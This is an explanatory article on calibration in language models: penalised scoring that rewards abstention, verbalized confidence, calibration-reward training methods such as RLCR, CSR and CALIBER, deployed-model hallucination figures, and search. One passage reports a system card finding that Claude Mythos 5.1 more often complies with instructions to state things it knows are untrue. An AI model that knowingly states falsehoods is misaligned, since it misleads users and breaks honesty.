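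Calibration is harder to assess in recent commercial models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed developers' reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each, developers reported results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figure. For multiple-choice and short-answer tests, they could calculate one from results they already have. Calibration is harder to measure for longer answers because a reply with ten claims has no single probability of being right, and researchers have not agreed on how to define one.

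## When systems state confidence or decline to answer

An assistant can answer a question, answer with a stated confidence, or decline to guess. A well-calibrated probability inside the model protects the person asking only if it affects which of these responses they get. Whether the assistant should answer depends on how likely the answer is to be true and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

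### The threshold for answering

Suppose that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one costs *L*, and abstention scores 0. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The table applies the rule to an answer that is 60% likely to be right and to a random guess at a stranger's birthday.

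| Penalty *L* | Answer only if *p* exceeds | Expected score, 60% answer | Expected score, random birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −8.97 |

The *p* in this rule is the chance that the answer is true, so the rule requires factual calibration. In the example of the town that 60% of documents wrongly date to 1874, a system that uses a base model's 0.6 as *p* will state the wrong year at a penalty of 1 and abstain at a penalty of 3, but no penalty will make it give the right year.

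Giving partial credit for abstention has the same effect as penalising errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that deducting 3 points for a wrong answer is equivalent to giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.75 from each of these scores and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3.

Scoring by accuracy alone sets *L* to zero, so even the birthday guess beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess beats abstaining on any test that scores each reply 1 or 0 and always scores abstention 0. If one of finitely many possible answers is right, the test-taker must assign at least one of them a nonzero probability, so giving that answer has a positive expected score. The researchers reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under its instructions, "I don't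 know" could score below a reply that contains fabrications.

Penalizing wrong answers reverses the ranking of two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but if each correct answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −56 per 100 questions, compared with −5 for GPT-5-mini.

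When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore scored lower in the ordinary test because it declined more questions, not because it knew less. It also chose fairly well which questions to decline. When free to abstain, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. Guessing on nearly all the others raised its overall accuracy by 5.8 points, which means only about 9% of the extra guesses were right.

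### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, in which the instructions to the model include the penalty for errors. They would add such instructions to the benchmarks developers already compete on, because a separate test for fabrication has little influence if all the others reward guessing.

In February 2026, they tried the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all the SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce fabrication, in which the model answered twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. When the prompt stated that there was no penalty, the model instead picked the better of its two answers. Each cell in the table shows the average score without the check, then with it.

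| Model | Penalty 0, not stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

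The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, so a developer who judges models by accuracy would reject it. But the share of wrong answers, which is the first column minus the second, also fell, from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Once the prompt stated the scoring, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

Even without the check, stating a penalty of 1 also raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so these models had some information about which answers were doubtful and could use it when a penalty was stated.

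The models abstained more often at higher stated penalties, but not often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers given were right, although the prompt's scoring made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above three-quarters.

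The consistency check works because doubtful answers tend to vary. If a model picks a stranger's birthday at random, two of its answers will match only once in 365 times. But the check can't detect the error when a model always gives the same wrong date, and a model that gives 1874 with probability 0.6 will give that year twice in a row 36% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a penalty for errors, so tests that leave it out are closer to ordinary use. A model could do well on open rubrics and still guess whenever nobody mentions a penalty. They also note that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1847", and that the experiment was not a controlled comparison between models. The experiment shows that the new scoring would favour a known remedy, but not that models developed under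 such scoring would fabricate less.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose a different reform, publishing a calibration score beside every accuracy score, and consider the two proposals compatible. Kalai and colleagues, however, object to using calibration error to measure fabrication. A system that always answers falsely with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the highest possible error. They argue that it is often better to withhold a doubtful answer than to give it with a low confidence number that some users will ignore. But a stated confidence lets users apply their own thresholds for accepting an answer, instead of the single threshold that abstention applies to everyone.

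### Confidence in words

A stated confidence is useful only if it is roughly right. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on trivia, school science and TruthfulQA. The confidence these assistants stated was often better calibrated than the confidence implied by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share of the most common one.

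On the trivia questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.140 with sampled answers and 0.068 when it stated a probability. On the science questions, asking only for a probability helped little, lowering the error from 0.256 to 0.234. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each, and using the most probable guess, lowered it to 0.065. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Reasoning step by step before answering did not help.

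The advantage did not always hold. Claude 1's stated confidence was worse calibrated than its sampled answers on the science questions, and on trivia it was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Even with four guesses, ChatGPT's error on TruthfulQA was 0.203.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, link stated confidence to the threshold rule. Imagine users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A user with threshold *t* accepts the answer if the stated confidence *s* is at least *t*, gains 1 if it is right and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) if it is wrong. That loss is the penalty *L* for which *t* is the correct threshold. Averaging over all users gives the Behavioral Alignment Score, or BAS:

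$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.90, and a wrong one scores −1.40. At 99% confidence, a wrong answer scores −3.62. If the stated confidence is *s* and the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$, which is highest when *s* equals *p*. The score therefore rewards honesty, and a system can always get zero by stating zero confidence in every answer.

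Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which newer systems have since overtaken. On SimpleQA, their accuracy was between 8.5% and 32.9%, and every model had a negative BAS, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. Calibration errors ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. On multiple-choice medical questions, every model had a positive BAS, and calibration errors were 0.14 or less.

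SimpleQA's deliberately hard questions exaggerate the models' overconfidence, but the models also failed to recognise that the questions were hard.

Calibration error can miss the worst failures. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error on SimpleQA, 0.68 and 0.69, but their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26. More of Llama's wrong answers had confidence close to 100%, and these would mislead even very cautious users.

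Asking for three candidate answers raised Llama's score to −0.25. Wu and colleagues also tried recalibration, which uses questions with known answers to learn a rule for converting stated confidence into a more accurate figure. The rule can lower confidence or make it equal for two answers, but it can't reverse which answer has the higher confidence. Recalibration reduced Llama's calibration error from 0.68 to 0.015 and raised its BAS to 0.02.

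That final score is less impressive than the drop in calibration error. Llama was right on 19.4% of the questions, and a system that stated 19.4% confidence every time would also score 0.02. Recalibration mostly replaced Llama's overconfidence with a confidence close to its average accuracy, whatever the question. This would stop users from relying on bad answers but give them little help in finding the good ones. The conversion rule may also fail if users ask easier or harder questions than those used to learn it.

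### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can instead train the model itself to state honest confidence. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives them no reason to do so. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for miscalibration. The model reasons, answers and then states a confidence *q*. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

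$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence *q* equals *p*, and the expected reward is then *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns zero.

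Log loss would not have this second property, even though it also rewards honest probabilities. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score higher, at 0. The squared penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Training with the ordinary reward produced 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, the same error the model would have if it always stated 100% confidence. Training with RLCR produced 62.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03.

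Only part of the improvement transferred to six other tests, which included SimpleQA and mathematics. The average calibration error on these tests was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. An error of 0.21 is still large for a user deciding whether to trust an answer.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, question whether training should target a stated confidence figure. They found that a model trained with RLCR gave different figures in responses that contained the same answer. Their method, calibration with semantic reward (CSR), trains the distribution of answers instead. The model produces eight responses to each question. In addition to the usual reward, a right response receives a reward equal to the share of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong response receives one equal to the share that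 disagree.

For example, suppose five responses are right and three are wrong. If the three wrong ones all give the same answer, each disagrees with five of the other seven and earns 0.71. If they give three different answers, each earns 1. Training therefore discourages the model from repeating the same wrong answer. The ordinary reward is still necessary, because a model that gets everything wrong could otherwise earn the maximum by giving a different answer each time.

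After training with CSR, the user samples several answers to a question and calculates confidence from how much their meanings vary. Confidence is 100% if all the answers agree and 50% if they split evenly between two meanings. Yu and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on HotpotQA and averaged each model's calibration error over that test and three others. The errors for the three models, in that order, were 0.108, 0.111 and 0.130 with CSR, and 0.163, 0.199 and 0.184 with RLCR, which trains models to state their confidence. For Mistral, another method that trains stated confidence did almost as well as CSR, with an error of 0.133. CSR also needs several samples per question, while a model can state its confidence in a single response.

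CSR achieves answer calibration differently from text prediction. It uses a judge of which answers are right to change each answer's share, rather than matching that share to the reference text, so that agreement becomes a sign of truth.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) returns to stated confidence, but trains the model to give it twice, before reasoning and after answering. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves such a problem, so the training target is the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, it can also use its reasoning, so the target is whether that answer is right. The table shows the calibration error of the second confidence estimate for a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics problems with numerical answers.

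| Training | Mathematics | GPQA (science) | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |

The mathematics figures make every method look slightly better than it is, because Finlay and colleagues used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report. But in the other three columns, training on mathematics also improved confidence on factual questions. Swapping the two targets made calibration worse on all three of those tests, which supports giving the two estimates different targets.

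SimpleQA remains the hardest case. The model got only 5% of the questions right, and an error of 0.296 means its stated confidence could still average about 35%.

A method can also have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With a larger, 30-billion-parameter model, a rival method in which the model states its confidence only before reasoning had an error of 0.023. But its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was only 51%, barely better than chance. CALIBER had an error of 0.022 and an AUROC of 80%.

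### Why confidence training falls short

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) reports a basic obstacle to these methods. Before any confidence training, three open reasoning models nearly always stated one of a few high confidence levels. They stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and their confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

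Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that a model actually produces. If π is the probability that the model states a certain confidence figure, the training signal for that figure is

$$\pi \times (\text{its expected reward} - \text{the average reward})$$

If a model states 30% confidence in only one response in 1,000, the training signal to state it more often is at most a thousandth of the difference in reward. The model therefore tends to shift between "90%" and "95%" rather than learn to use 30%.

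When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise. Its confidence also responded weakly to difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Even so, the trained model's AUROC averaged 82% over eight mathematics tests, compared with 72% for the original model.

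To fix this, they add a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the response is correct, or 0 if it is not. They then select equal numbers of examples for each target, so the training covers the whole range of confidence. The model learns to state confidence from all the examples, but learns reasoning only from those with correct responses.

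This remedy lowered RLCR's calibration error from 0.31 to 0.18 on eight tests of general reasoning and factual knowledge, which differed from the mathematics used for training. It also lowered the errors of four other methods to between 0.17 and 0.19. Confidence on unfamiliar tasks therefore still differed from accuracy by 17 to 19 percentage points on average.

### Deployed models in 2026

Large commercial models have improved quickly on closed-book questions, which they must answer without looking anything up. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a difficult closed-book test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. Its main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1. The best models then scored only slightly above zero. GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 results with 44. In later results, Gemini 4 Carbon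 scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Fable 5.1 had scored 43 in September, so gaps of two or three points between models mean little.

Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its index of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong and that it gave no full answer to the other 10% of questions. If it had guessed wrongly on all of those, its index would have been 36. Abstention therefore contributed at most ten points, and the rest reflects its accuracy.

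Under the threshold rule, more cautious users would apply a larger penalty to wrong answers. At a penalty of 3, the same answers would score 68 − 66, or about 2 points per 100 questions. At a penalty of 9, they would score about −130. The model might abstain more if the prompt included those penalties, but given its default behaviour, someone who needs to be 90% sure should not accept every answer it gives to questions this hard.

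A low rate of wrong answers isn't enough either. In the September results, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It has only about a billion parameters, too few to answer most of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer.

Developers report a similar trade-off in their own models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, answered 41% correctly.

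Later models are not always more cautious. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, so it would score higher on a test of accuracy alone, but its net score is slightly lower. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models did when instructions call for a statement it knows is untrue, provided it expects little harm. Good confidence estimates would not prevent these false statements, because the model already knows they are untrue.

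None of these figures measures calibration, because they don't take into account how confident the model was in each answer.

### Search and retrieval

Many deployed assistants can search the web, so closed-book tests don't measure how often users see errors. Search gives an assistant a third option besides answering and abstaining. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3, and abstaining scores 0. If someone asks for a stranger's birthday, a random guess has an expected score of about −3. If searching deducts 0.1 and has an even chance of finding a record that is 98% reliable, then searching, and abstaining when nothing turns up, has an expected score of 0.5 × (0.98 − 0.06) − 0.1, or 0.36. So an assistant with low confidence should often search rather than refuse.

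Some lower bounds on fabrication don't apply to a system that can look facts up. But Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions will remain unanswerable, such as those about unlisted birthdays. A benchmark that counts only right answers will still reward guessing on such questions.

The assistant also has to judge whether the documents it found are enough. Damani and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA by giving a model eight paragraphs that might or might not contain the answer. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence did not indicate which answers were right. After RLCR, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time. In many cases, though, the model's confidence still doesn't reflect inadequate evidence.

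Retrieved text can contain the same errors as training text. An assistant that looks up the town's founding date will usually find 1874, and can then cite a source for the mistake. Search helps only if the assistant can recognise that the town archive is better evidence than hundreds of pages copied from one another.
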